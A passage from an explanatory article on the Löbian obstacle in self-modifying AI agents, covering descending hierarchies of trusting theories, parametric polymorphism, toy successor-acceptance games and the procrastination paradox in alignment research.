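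- **Trust in its own program.** A parent in T₅ trusts a child in T₄ but has no proof that its own conclusions tomorrow, still in T₅, will be true. Suppose somebody offers the agent with the registers one point to switch itself off before it has found the answer. It can prove that accepting earns a point. It cannot prove that its later self would do better, or even that it would avoid losing 1,000.
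- **Trust in outside copies of its own reasoning.** If the dam program receives a theorem from a program at another dam that uses the same proof system, it should be able to believe the theorem without repeating the proof. Weaver's machine, which had to check every line of its assistant's proofs, lacked this kind of trust.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to find a precise difficulty in a simple setting and start work on it. They did not claim that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI, recommend their formalism for a real system, or suggest that a realistic agent with uncertain knowledge and limited computing time would be a larger version of it. Yudkowsky compared this to chess. A description of a perfect player with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess program, but someone who cannot give even that description does not yet understand the problem. The comparison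 is a good argument for studying simple cases, but it does not show that this one has much in common with a realistic agent, and critics have concentrated on that question.

### Whether trust needs a proof of soundness

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts Löb's theorem but denies that it creates a problem for trust. An agent's symbols have meaning only through a mapping from formulas to things in its environment, and no logic can guarantee that this mapping is right. A chess program whose rules omit castling will draw false conclusions about some games, however well it reasons. An agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore believe, without proof, that its logic leads to truths about its environment. The essay calls this a metalogical belief and argues that it applies to proofs from any source, so an agent that acts on its own proofs in a logic L has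 just as much reason to act on its child's proofs in L. If events show that the logic led to a false conclusion, the agent should revise the logic.

A critic in the discussion under *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* asked what the agent would do with its belief that L is sound. If the agent adds the belief as an axiom, it reasons in a stronger logic, L′, and can trust a child that uses L. But it can't trust a child that shares the belief, because that child also reasons in L′. This is one step of the descending hierarchy. If the agent doesn't use the belief in its reasoning, it reasons as before and still fails to approve the child. The critic also pointed out that Löb's theorem stops an agent from accepting in advance all the proofs its child might find, but not from accepting a proof it already has.

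The essay's author answered that both agents could hold the stronger beliefs but accept only proofs in L. The author also rejected the definition of trust behind the obstacle, arguing that an agent should count as trusting itself. The critic later conceded having insisted too strongly on one definition of trust. But changing the definition doesn't change what the agent does, because the parent with the registers builds a child only when it has proved a certain statement, and it cannot prove that statement.

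The designers could instead change the rule so that a parent may build any child that demands proofs in L. That would be a new kind of agent, and they would have to show that the new rule allows no harmful action. The critic repeatedly asked for such a design, and the essay does not supply one. The essay does fairly point out that the designers trust L without a proof in L and can use that trust when they decide what to build. The obstacle arises when they want the agent to draw the same conclusion itself.

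### Weakening the logic of belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proposes changing the logic itself. Philosophers and game theorists describe ideal reasoners with formulas such as Bφ, "the agent believes φ", and Kφ, "the agent knows φ". In the standard logics, B and K obey the same three rules as □. An agent believes whatever the logic proves, and it believes ψ if it believes both φ and φ → ψ. If it believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ, a property called *positive introspection*. When the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, the proof of Löb's theorem works for B as it does for □.

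Ahrenbach calls the result a crash. In the standard logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction, so B⊥ → ⊥ is a theorem, and the agent believes it. By Löb's theorem for B, the agent then believes ⊥. The standard logic of knowledge has the axiom Kφ → φ, because nobody can know something false. With that axiom, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence.

Ahrenbach keeps truth for knowledge and consistency for belief, and gives up introspection:

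| Axiom | Meaning | Ahrenbach's logic |
|---|---|---|
| Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true | keeps it |
| ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | Its beliefs do not contradict each other | keeps it |
| Kφ → Bφ | It believes what it knows | keeps it |
| Kφ → KKφ, Bφ → BBφ | It knows what it knows, and believes that it believes what it believes | drops both |
| ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | It knows what it does not know, and likewise for belief | drops both |
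| Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | If it believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ | adds it |

A second version of the logic has a weaker final axiom, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ, which means that if the agent believes φ, it does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger alternative, Bφ → BKφ, under which an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ. Since knowledge implies belief, that axiom would bring back positive introspection.

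An agent without positive introspection can believe something without believing that it believes it. Ahrenbach regards this as realistic for humans, but it is an odd limitation for a program that can read its own memory. An agent that reasons in PA cannot give up positive introspection, because for provability it is the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ, which PA proves. The designers could remove it only by replacing PA with a different theory.

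In exchange, the agent can believe "if I believe p, then p" without already believing p, which Löb's theorem would otherwise rule out. But the logic permits this belief without implying it, so a parent would still need some other reason to accept everything its child believes.

The half of the logic that deals with knowledge has a worse problem. Ahrenbach wants agents that can reason about self-referential sentences, such as a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D. Therefore the agent does not know D, and since this is equivalent to D, the logic has proved D. But the agent knows everything the logic proves, so it knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument, the knower paradox, does not use introspection, so giving up introspection does not prevent it. The argument does not apply to belief, because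 the logic has no axiom that beliefs are true.

### Billions of rewrites without proof

Other critics doubt that a self-modifying agent needs formal proofs. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) put several such doubts to Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended two of MIRI's workshops. Fallenstein thought a real AI might prove how its program would behave on an ideal computer, then estimate the chance that a real computer would go wrong, for instance because a cosmic ray hit a transistor. Fallenstein did not expect the AI to prove that its actions would turn out well.

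Fallenstein's case for proof rests on how many times an AI might rewrite itself. Suppose it does so a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal. On average there will be a thousand corruptions, and the chance of none is practically zero. Keeping the risk of each rewrite below one in 100 billion would give the goal a 99% chance of surviving. Fallenstein argued that tests can't establish so small a risk, because the AI has to know how an early rewrite will turn out after its successors have become far more capable and spread through the solar system, and it can't simulate that. The only way Fallenstein knew to become confident enough about such a situation was a formal proof checked by a computer.

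Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using a statistical tool, the *martingale*, instead. In the simplest case, a martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a measure of danger starts at 1, never falls below 0, and never rises on average from one rewrite to the next. Then the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many rewrites follow. The risk doesn't add up step by step, because the failures are correlated. Proofs correlate failures in a similar way, because every correct proof from true axioms has a true conclusion. Fallenstein agreed that the martingale approach allows slightly larger risks at some steps, but replied that most steps would still need extremely high confidence. The calculation also assumes that the danger does not rise on average, and somebody has to establish this for rewrites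 that nobody has seen yet.

Muehlhauser also imagined John Doe, who feels sure that he could modify himself many times and keep his goals if he had enough time to think about each change. Fallenstein thought Doe was probably wrong. People's changes to themselves are small next to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and a self-improving AI would probably go much further than that. Fallenstein expected that if Doe did succeed, he would do it by proving theorems and having a computer check them. Muehlhauser added that people's values often change even though their brains keep the same basic design. These replies show that human experience is weak evidence that careful thought is enough, though they leave open whether formal proof is the only alternative.

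A commenter in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* objected that almost any learning is a form of self-modification, which existing AI programs do all the time. Fallenstein's answers to Muehlhauser suggest a reply. An AI could rely on experience when it changes its image processing, because it can recover from mistakes there. It would need more certainty before changing the code that checks whether later rewrites keep the goal. Muehlhauser doubted that formal verification could cover a whole AI, given how much computation and human labor it takes. Fallenstein expected verification to be easier for future AIs, partly because designers could build them to represent their reasons for trusting code in a form close to a formal proof.

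Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, understood MIRI to be assuming that robust reasoning would resemble logic closely enough to face the same obstacles. MIRI replied that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. But Löb's theorem applies less directly to systems that are less like theorem provers. Fallenstein answered that similar self-referential arguments also affect simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning, so the difficulty would probably remain if an agent used probabilities instead of proofs.

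Much of the disagreement is about how an agent would check its successors. Engineers already prove useful facts about programs by analyzing the code, which they write so that the analysis is manageable. An agent that built only successors it could analyze this way would not need to trust their proofs in advance. But the first program in a long chain cannot analyze the millionth, which a far more capable program will write using ideas the first one lacks. The first program would have to rely on the proofs that the programs in between required, and this reliance needs the inference that Löb's theorem blocks.

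## Endless chains of successors that trust one another, from 2012

In the finite hierarchy of theories, every chain of trust ends with an agent that reasons in PA. In 2012 researchers began looking for chains that never end. Löb's theorem rules out a consistent theory that proves its own soundness, so each attempt changes either the theory the agents use or the statement a parent has to prove about its child.

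### Three repairs that fail

The LessWrong contributor cousin_it described a small game for testing such ideas in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). Somebody asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise, X loses. X can find out at once whether PA proves a given sentence, so computing time doesn't matter.

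X can win by refusing every successor, or by accepting only exact copies of itself. It also wins if it accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner, but then the Löbian obstacle stops it from accepting itself.

A natural repair is to let the rule refer to the agent that follows it. X assumes that it is a winner, and accepts Y exactly when PA proves φ, the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, because φ is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every other program. A winner accepts only winners, so if X accepts Y, then φ holds. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so X accepts Y even if Y always refuses chocolate.

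Another idea extends the rule that lets Weaver's machine act on a proof of □φ as well as on a proof of φ, so that the parent may act if PA proves φ, □φ, □□φ or the same sentence behind any number of boxes. The new rule permits the same actions as the old one, though the parent may find a permission sooner. What PA proves about provability is true, so if PA proves □φ, then φ has a proof that the parent could have acted on. To approve a child, the parent still has to infer "the child's action reaches the goal" from "the child's action has a proof at some depth". If that inference could be made in PA for a sentence φ, PA could also prove □φ → φ.

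The third repair uses a hierarchy of theories with no lowest level. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that uses T₀ can build a successor that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and so on without end. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular because each theory refers to the next.

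All the theories in this sequence are inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and reason in PA with E as an extra axiom. Take a consistent theory Tₖ from the sequence. It contains PA and proves that Tₖ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves E. PA plus E is therefore part of a consistent theory, so it is consistent. This argument is a proof in PA plus E of its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory has such a proof. So PA refutes E, and no theory in the sequence is consistent.

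In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) use a similar argument to prove a general theorem, which they credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. Suppose a program can list a sequence of theories, and a basic theory of arithmetic proves that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent. Then the first theory is inconsistent.

### Herreshoff's condition

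The general theorem applies only if arithmetic proves, as a single statement, that *every* theory in the sequence trusts the next. PA often proves each case of a general statement without proving the statement itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* presents Marcello Herreshoff's way of using this gap.

Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the set theory ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. Herreshoff's Tₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

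> ψ(n) → for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

An agent that reasons in T₅ can check that the number 5 codes no such proof, and then use the whole soundness schema for T₆. If ZF is consistent, the same works for every n. But PA cannot prove "ψ(n) holds for every n", because this would amount to proving that ZF is consistent.

The proof that these theories are consistent has three steps.

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. PA can check that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₙ have no effect and Tₙ proves the same sentences as PA. Counting back from Tₙ to T₀, the theories then form the finite hierarchy, and ZF proves that they are all consistent.
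2. ZF can carry out step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
3. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZF can check the contradiction line by line, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF is then inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₁ must then also be consistent, because T₀ proves that it is, and if T₁ contained a contradiction, T₀ would prove that as well and so be inconsistent itself. The same reasoning applies to T₂ and every later theory.

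However, every Tₙ proves a false theorem, that ZF is inconsistent. If we add "ZF is consistent" to every Tₙ, all the conditions ψ(n) follow immediately, so PA can prove that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. By the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, the enlarged theories are then inconsistent, so each original Tₙ must disprove "ZF is consistent".

An agent in T₀ thus concludes that some number N codes a contradiction in ZF. T_N would then prove no more than PA does, and an agent reasoning in T_N could not approve another agent of the same kind. The first agent therefore believes that its line of successors will end. This belief is false, because every generation finds that its own number does not code a contradiction and builds the next generation.

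This belief can affect what the agent does. Suppose a maintenance lock will hold the dam's gates shut until a computer, checking the numbers one after another, finds a proof of a contradiction in ZF. A dam program that reasons in T₀ could prove that the lock will open some day. If its goal allowed high water for a limited time, it might accept the lock even though the lock would never open.

Albert Visser had already built such a sequence in 1988, according to Łełyk and Walsh's *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025). Each of his theories proves the full soundness schema for the next. Their version of his proof also depends on whether small numbers code a contradiction in ZF. In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), Visser wrote that such hierarchies "rest on presumption". Someone who accepts the first theory claims to know that the second is sound, someone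 who accepts the second claims the same about the third, and so on, with no final theory to support the rest.

### Endless trust without false theorems

A MIRI workshop in December 2013 produced a sequence whose theories prove only true sentences. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes this joint work with Paul Christiano. Each theory, here called Uₙ, asserts less about the next one than Herreshoff's Tₙ does. It has a single axiom beyond those of PA:

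> ψ(n) → Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

In this version ψ(n) refers to ZFC instead of ZF. The three-step proof works as before and shows that every Uₙ is consistent if ZFC is. The extra axiom of each Uₙ states only that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it is then true, and so is everything Uₙ proves. Fallenstein notes that almost the same trick works if ψ(n) refers to proofs in U₀ itself, which makes ZFC unnecessary. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already proved that a computable sequence of sound theories can each prove the next consistent, and the workshop applied this idea to agents.

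A parent in Uₙ knows that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is enough for it to trust one kind of theorem that Uₙ₊₁ proves. Call a property *checkable* if a program can always decide whether a given number has it, and suppose Uₙ₊₁ proves "for all k, P(k)", where P is checkable. If this were false, P would fail for some number. Uₙ₊₁ could then prove that P fails for that number, because P is checkable, so Uₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. The parent knows that it isn't, so it can conclude that P(k) holds for all k.

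Many safety goals have this form. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give the example "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", for every ℓ, in a world that a computer could simulate. The dam program's goal also qualifies if a program can calculate the water level at hour k from its model of the river. An agent with such a goal can approve a successor, which can approve another, without end. (Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that maximize a sum of utilities in which later times count for less.)

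The restriction matters because a consistent theory can prove false statements about what exists. Herreshoff's theories do this when they prove that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. If a child in Uₙ₊₁ proves that somebody will repair the spillway one day, the parent cannot conclude that the repair will happen, because finding the spillway still broken on any particular day would not refute the claim. The parent can trust a proof that the spillway will be repaired within thirty days, because that claim is checkable. Designers who use the sequence must therefore give their goals deadlines, even for tasks where any date would do.

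Herreshoff's agents are safer than their false belief suggests because their theories are consistent, so any theorem of the form "for all k, P(k)" is true. If a dam program in T₀ proves that an action keeps the water below the line at every hour, the action will do so. The maintenance lock is dangerous only for a program whose goal requires something to happen "some day".

In both sequences, each theory is weaker than the one before. Uₙ proves everything that Uₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Uₙ₊₁ cannot prove. Fallenstein points out that the theories eventually stop getting weaker by one standard measure, the *proof-theoretic ordinal*, which is roughly how far past infinity a theory can justify arguments by induction. This ordinal never rises along the chain, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein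 conjectured that it never falls at all.

### How far such trust can reach

Pakhomov and Walsh found the boundary between Herreshoff's full trust and the limited trust of the sound sequence. They sort statements by how many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in front of a checkable property P. They then ask whether a program can list an endless sequence of theories in which no theory proves a false statement of a given form, and each theory proves that the next one proves no false statement of that form.

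| Form of statement | Example | Does an endless list exist? |
|---|---|---|
| For all k, P(k) | The water is below the line at every hour | Yes |
| For all k there is an m such that P(k, m) | After every alarm, somebody inspects the dam | Yes |
| For all k there is an m such that for all j, P(k, m, j) | After every change of design, there comes a day from which the level never again exceeds the line | No |

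The theories that Pakhomov and Walsh construct for the second row have a false axiom, but it does not lead to any false theorem of that form. According to the axiom, a certain fragment of arithmetic proves a false statement that something exists. Any such proof would need an infinitely large code number. This is much like Herreshoff's imaginary contradiction in ZF.

The proof for the third row drops the first theory from the list. Suppose a suitable list exists. The claim "every theory on it, from the second onward, proves the next one sound" has the form in the second row, because it says that for every theory there is a proof. The first theory has no false theorems of the third form, so it is consistent with every true statement of the second form, including this claim. The first theory also proves that the second is sound. So "a suitable list exists" is consistent, with the shortened list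 as the example. Basic arithmetic plus the assumption that such a list exists therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem the assumption is false.

This result makes some form of Herreshoff's false theorem unavoidable. If a program can list the theories and each one proves the full soundness schema for the next, the first theory must prove a false sentence. Replacing ψ(n) with a better condition could change which false sentence it proves, but it would still prove at least one.

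Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether such sequences could exist if no program can produce the list, for instance because producing it requires a solution to Turing's halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one describes the list. The sequences exist if the list only needs a formula of arithmetic that picks out each theory's axioms. They do not exist if the list must supply a program that generates each theory's axioms and if each theory can prove that the list has a next entry. A parent that writes its child's code needs the program, so the negative answer is the relevant one for agents.

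### A theory with an unknown number

In August 2012, before these sequences, Fallenstein had tried to keep all the agents in one theory. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes a game in which an opponent offers a new program in every round. The program in charge can take its winnings, destroy itself and lose everything, or double the score and hand control to the new program. The opponent wants the program in charge to destroy itself, so a good player doubles only when the new program is safe and will itself accept only safe programs. Fallenstein's first proof contained an error, and a corrected version followed later that month.

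Fallenstein called the method the *parametric polymorphism trick*, after a feature of programming languages that lets one piece of code work with many types of data. Here one theory works at every level of a hierarchy. Fallenstein extends the language of PA with a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. For each formula φ, the theory T_κ has the axiom

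> If κ > 0, then for every x: if T_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Unlike the sequences, T_κ is a single theory whose axioms refer to proofs in T_κ itself. Löb's theorem does not rule this out because when T_κ proves a sentence, the axiom gives a slightly different one.

Induction shows that the axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially because their condition "κ > 0" fails. Now suppose the axioms are all true when κ is n, so that every theorem of T_κ is also true when κ is n. Let κ be n + 1, and suppose T_κ proves φ(x). Replacing κ with κ − 1 in φ(x) gives a statement that means what φ(x) means when κ is n, which is true. So the axioms also hold when κ is n + 1.

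To use this theory, the dam program must change its rule so that it takes an action only if T_κ proves that the action will keep the water below the line for the next κ hours. Suppose κ is 3, so at time 0 the parent has to guarantee safety up to time 3. A child that took over at time 1 and followed the same rule would act only if it had proved in T_κ that the water would stay down for κ hours from then. The axiom lets the parent count on κ − 1 of those hours, or two hours, which takes it to time 3. The parent has to check only the first hour itself.

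The parent does not need to know that κ is 3. If κ is 0, the rule requires no guarantee. If κ is larger, the parent has checked the first hour, and the child's proofs cover the other κ − 1. This argument is a proof in T_κ, so the parent may build the child. At time 1 the child can build its own successor by the same argument, with a guarantee that reaches to time 4. Someone outside can see that any action the rule allows is safe for κ hours, whatever κ is, and therefore safe forever.

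The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion. T_κ is true when κ is 0, so the agent cannot prove even that κ is greater than 0. The parent can learn from the child's proofs that the water will stay down for κ hours, but not for ten hours or for all time. It cannot rule out that κ is 0 and the child reasons in an inconsistent theory. The parent approves the child anyway because, if κ is 0, the parent's goal requires nothing of the future.

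The designers also can't add "κ > 0" as an axiom. Replacing κ with κ − 1 has no effect on a sentence φ that does not mention κ, so the theory would prove its own soundness for all such sentences. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every such sentence. If the soundness axioms referred only to the old theory, without the added axiom, the parent could trust a child that used the old theory, one step down the finite hierarchy, but not a child that used the parent's own theory.

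In May 2014 a contributor listed as Squark in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* collection tried to remove this limit by replacing ordinary numbers with infinite ordinals. An agent that could verify that its ordinal was at least ω would then know that its chain of successors had no end. But Fallenstein's induction always steps from a number to the one before it, and ω has no ordinal immediately before it. Squark found that the proof failed there and withdrew the construction, but left the post online for its discussion.

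### Successors no worse than their parents

The chocolate game suggests a different approach, in which X does not have to prove that Y is a winner. In the discussion of Fallenstein's first post, Wei Dai proposed an early example, a program that accepts variants of itself, such as faster versions, if it can prove that they behave as it does. Yudkowsky objected that such rules treat "modify myself" differently from other actions. If the dam program built a copy of itself out of new transistors, the special rule for successors would not cover the copy, because it would be just another object in the program's environment.

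cousin_it proposed a more general rule: say yes to chocolate, and accept Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Steps here are generations, not steps of computation. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. More exactly, PA has to prove that for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y.

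X accepts itself, since the condition is trivial when Y is X. X is also a winner if PA's theorems are true. It cannot lose in one step, because it takes the chocolate, so a program that it accepts cannot lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and neither can a program that it accepts. By induction, the same holds for every number of steps.

This rule differs by a single generation from the one that accepted every program. Under the old rule, PA could prove that whatever X accepted met the rule's own condition. Under the new one, if X accepts Y and X cannot lose within n steps, PA can conclude only that Y cannot lose within n − 1 steps, since a loss by Y becomes a loss by X one generation later. The condition requires n steps, so Löb's theorem does not apply. cousin_it was unsure whether the rule was related to parametric polymorphism, but both avoid Löb's theorem by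 dropping one step at each generation.

X can also accept some programs that PA cannot prove to be winners. One is the cautious program from the start of the game, which accepts only programs that PA proves to be winners. X accepts every program that the cautious program accepts, so if the cautious program loses, X loses at least as fast. PA can prove this, and X accepts the cautious program as its successor.

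James Payor published another rule for the same game in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), noting that a forum contributor called Giles had suggested the idea thirteen years earlier. It changes the definition of a good program:

> X is *good* if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, PA proves that Y is good.

X takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is good. To accept itself, X needs a proof in PA that X is good. The first half of the definition of "good" holds because X takes the chocolate, and the second half becomes "if PA proves that Y is good, then PA proves that Y is good", which is trivially true. Under the usual definition, in which a good program accepts only good programs, the second half would be "if PA proves that Y is good, then Y is good", and Löb's theorem would block the proof.

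The definition of "good" refers to itself. A commenter objected that many different properties might satisfy it, and that agents built with different versions would then not trust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because PA proves, by Löb's theorem, that all these versions are equivalent.

When Payor's agent accepts Y, it has a proof that Y takes the chocolate. It also knows that there will be proofs that Y's own successors are "good", but it cannot conclude from the existence of those proofs that those successors take the chocolate. The designers can draw this conclusion for every generation because they trust PA. The 2017 and 2025 rules are thus the kind of design that the critic of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* had asked for, in which the agents act as if they trusted PA and the designers supply the argument that this is safe.

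Payor calls the construction brittle. It works because the extra "PA proves" in the definition matches the successor's proof search. The agent rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, even though this successor is just as safe if PA is sound. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to both rules, because the game separates accepting a successor from everything else a program does.

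### The four requirements

None of the constructions unconditionally meets all four of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirements.

| Construction | Endless trust | General statements | Own later conclusions | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's theories | Yes, but each theory is weaker than the last | Yes, if the proofs are in a later theory | Yes, if the agent moves to the next theory first | Only copies in a later theory |
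| Fallenstein's sound theories | Yes, for "for all k, P(k)" goals, but each theory is weaker | As above, for "for all k, P(k)" only | As above, for "for all k, P(k)" only | As above, for "for all k, P(k)" only |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, in one theory, for goals that cover κ steps | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 |
| Squark's ordinal version | No valid proof | No valid proof | No valid proof | No valid proof |
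| The 2017 and 2025 rules | Yes, in PA, within the game | No | The agent accepts itself but cannot prove its conclusions true | No |

The constructions differ on the second requirement, belief in general statements, as Goodstein sequences show. For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. An agent in Herreshoff's T₀ can conclude that all the sequences reach 0, because it trusts T₁, which contains PA. An agent in Fallenstein's U₀ cannot use its trust in U₁ this way, because "the sequence reaches 0" means that there is a step at which it does. Under polymorphism the agent proves only "if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0" and cannot remove the condition. Agents that follow the 2017 or 2025 rule reason in PA and cannot draw the conclusion at all.

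The fourth requirement, trust in copies elsewhere, is especially hard for the descending sequences. Two dams might run copies of the same program, both in T₅, and exchange theorems to save work. Neither program can trust the other, because T₅ would have to prove its own soundness. If one moves to T₆, the program in T₅ can trust it, but it cannot trust the program in T₅. Łełyk and Walsh point out that consistent theories cannot form a circle in which each proves the next one consistent, because the first could then prove its own consistency. Adding more dams would not help, because at least one program would still have to check the proofs it receives.

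## Agents that reason about their own future versions, 2013 to 2015

In the chocolate game, accepting a successor is a special kind of move. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares studied an agent that instead treats its future versions as part of its environment, as in Orseau and Ring's model, and judges a rewrite by expected utility, like any other action.

### A suggester and a verifier

The agent makes an observation o and picks an action a. The action includes what the agent does in the world and which program it will run afterwards, so keeping its current program is one of the options. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, but it never has to calculate a value.

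A *fallback policy* gives a default action for every observation. For the dam program, it might be the gate settings in the operating manual. A second component, the *suggester*, looks for something better. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because it can only propose an action together with a proof, in a theory T such as ZFC, of the target theorem:

> EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action)

A short, simple program, the *verifier*, checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise it takes the fallback action. So if everything T proves is true, the agent's expected utility is never lower than the fallback policy's.

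Fallenstein and Soares relate the design to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback policy of doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world, and the suggester may find ways to do good. Doing nothing can still be a bad default, for instance at a dam during a flood.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

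Under the Vingean principle, a parent agent must judge a smarter successor proposed by the suggester without predicting the successor's particular actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the parent could predict all those actions, the successor would not be smarter. The principle is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves.

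GreaterWrong's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they had good reason to believe that it would play to win. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could predict the moves by doing Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle someone could, but they would be running Deep Blue by hand.

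According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the standard model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, does not respect the Vingean principle. Formal proofs can respect it, because a proof can cover all of a successor's possible actions without listing them. Arbital's corresponding rule for tiling agents is that a successor's observations, internal state and actions may appear only in statements about "every" or "some" case.

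The argument for a successor of the same design follows this rule. Suppose action a installs a successor that will make an observation o′ and then take the action s(o′). Let f(o′) be the successor's fallback action, T′ the theory in which it checks proofs, and EU′ the expected utility from that point on. The parent's suggester would like to prove the target theorem for a as follows:

1. EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, s(o′)) over all the observations o′ that may come next, weighted by their probabilities.
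2. If the successor always took its fallback action, this average would be at least EU(o, fallback action).
3. For every o′, either s(o′) is the fallback action f(o′), or T′ proves that EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f(o′)).
4. **If T′ proves an inequality of this kind, the inequality is true.**
5. So for every o′, EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f(o′)).
6. So EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment and the new fallback policy. Line 3 follows from the successor's code. Line 4 is the soundness schema for T′, the only line that the Löbian obstacle blocks. If the successor uses the parent's theory, so that T′ is T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove line 4 only if it also proves that *every* action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst possible policy.

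### A button that nobody presses

The designers could add line 4 to T as an axiom, since the diagonal lemma lets them write down a theory that extends ZFC and includes its own soundness schema. By Gödel's second theorem, however, this theory is inconsistent. The *procrastination paradox*, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows that the inconsistency can affect a practical decision.

An agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces exactly the same situation at the next step. Its fallback action is to press. Before pressing, it considers doing nothing:

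> At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing it. Whatever I prove is true. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I don't need to press it now.

The agent does nothing. At the next step it reasons in the same way and again does nothing, so the button stays up forever.

With the soundness schema, this reasoning becomes a formal proof. Pressing the button has an expected utility of 1. Doing nothing has the same expected utility as whatever the agent does next, which by line 3 is either pressing the button or an action that T proves to be at least as good. By line 4, the proof is correct, so doing nothing has an expected utility of at least 1. This is the target theorem for doing nothing, and the verifier accepts it.

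An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot complete this argument, because it doesn't have line 4. Without a valid proof, it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

But for the same reason, this agent can't hand its work to a better program of the same design. Leaving the button for tomorrow and installing a better dam program both require the agent to infer that a later version will act well because it will have a proof. The agent must sometimes be able to make this inference to accept obviously good successors, but if it can always make it, it may put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

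Consistency alone does not prevent the paradox. An agent at step n that reasons in Herreshoff's theory Tₙ can trust everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves. It can prove that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that somebody will eventually press it. So it waits, and every later agent waits too. This is consistent with the agents' false belief that some number N codes a contradiction in ZF. The agent at step N could not trust its successor and would have to press the button, but no such number exists. Fallenstein's sound theories avoid this outcome because they do not let an agent trust a successor's proof that something will eventually happen.

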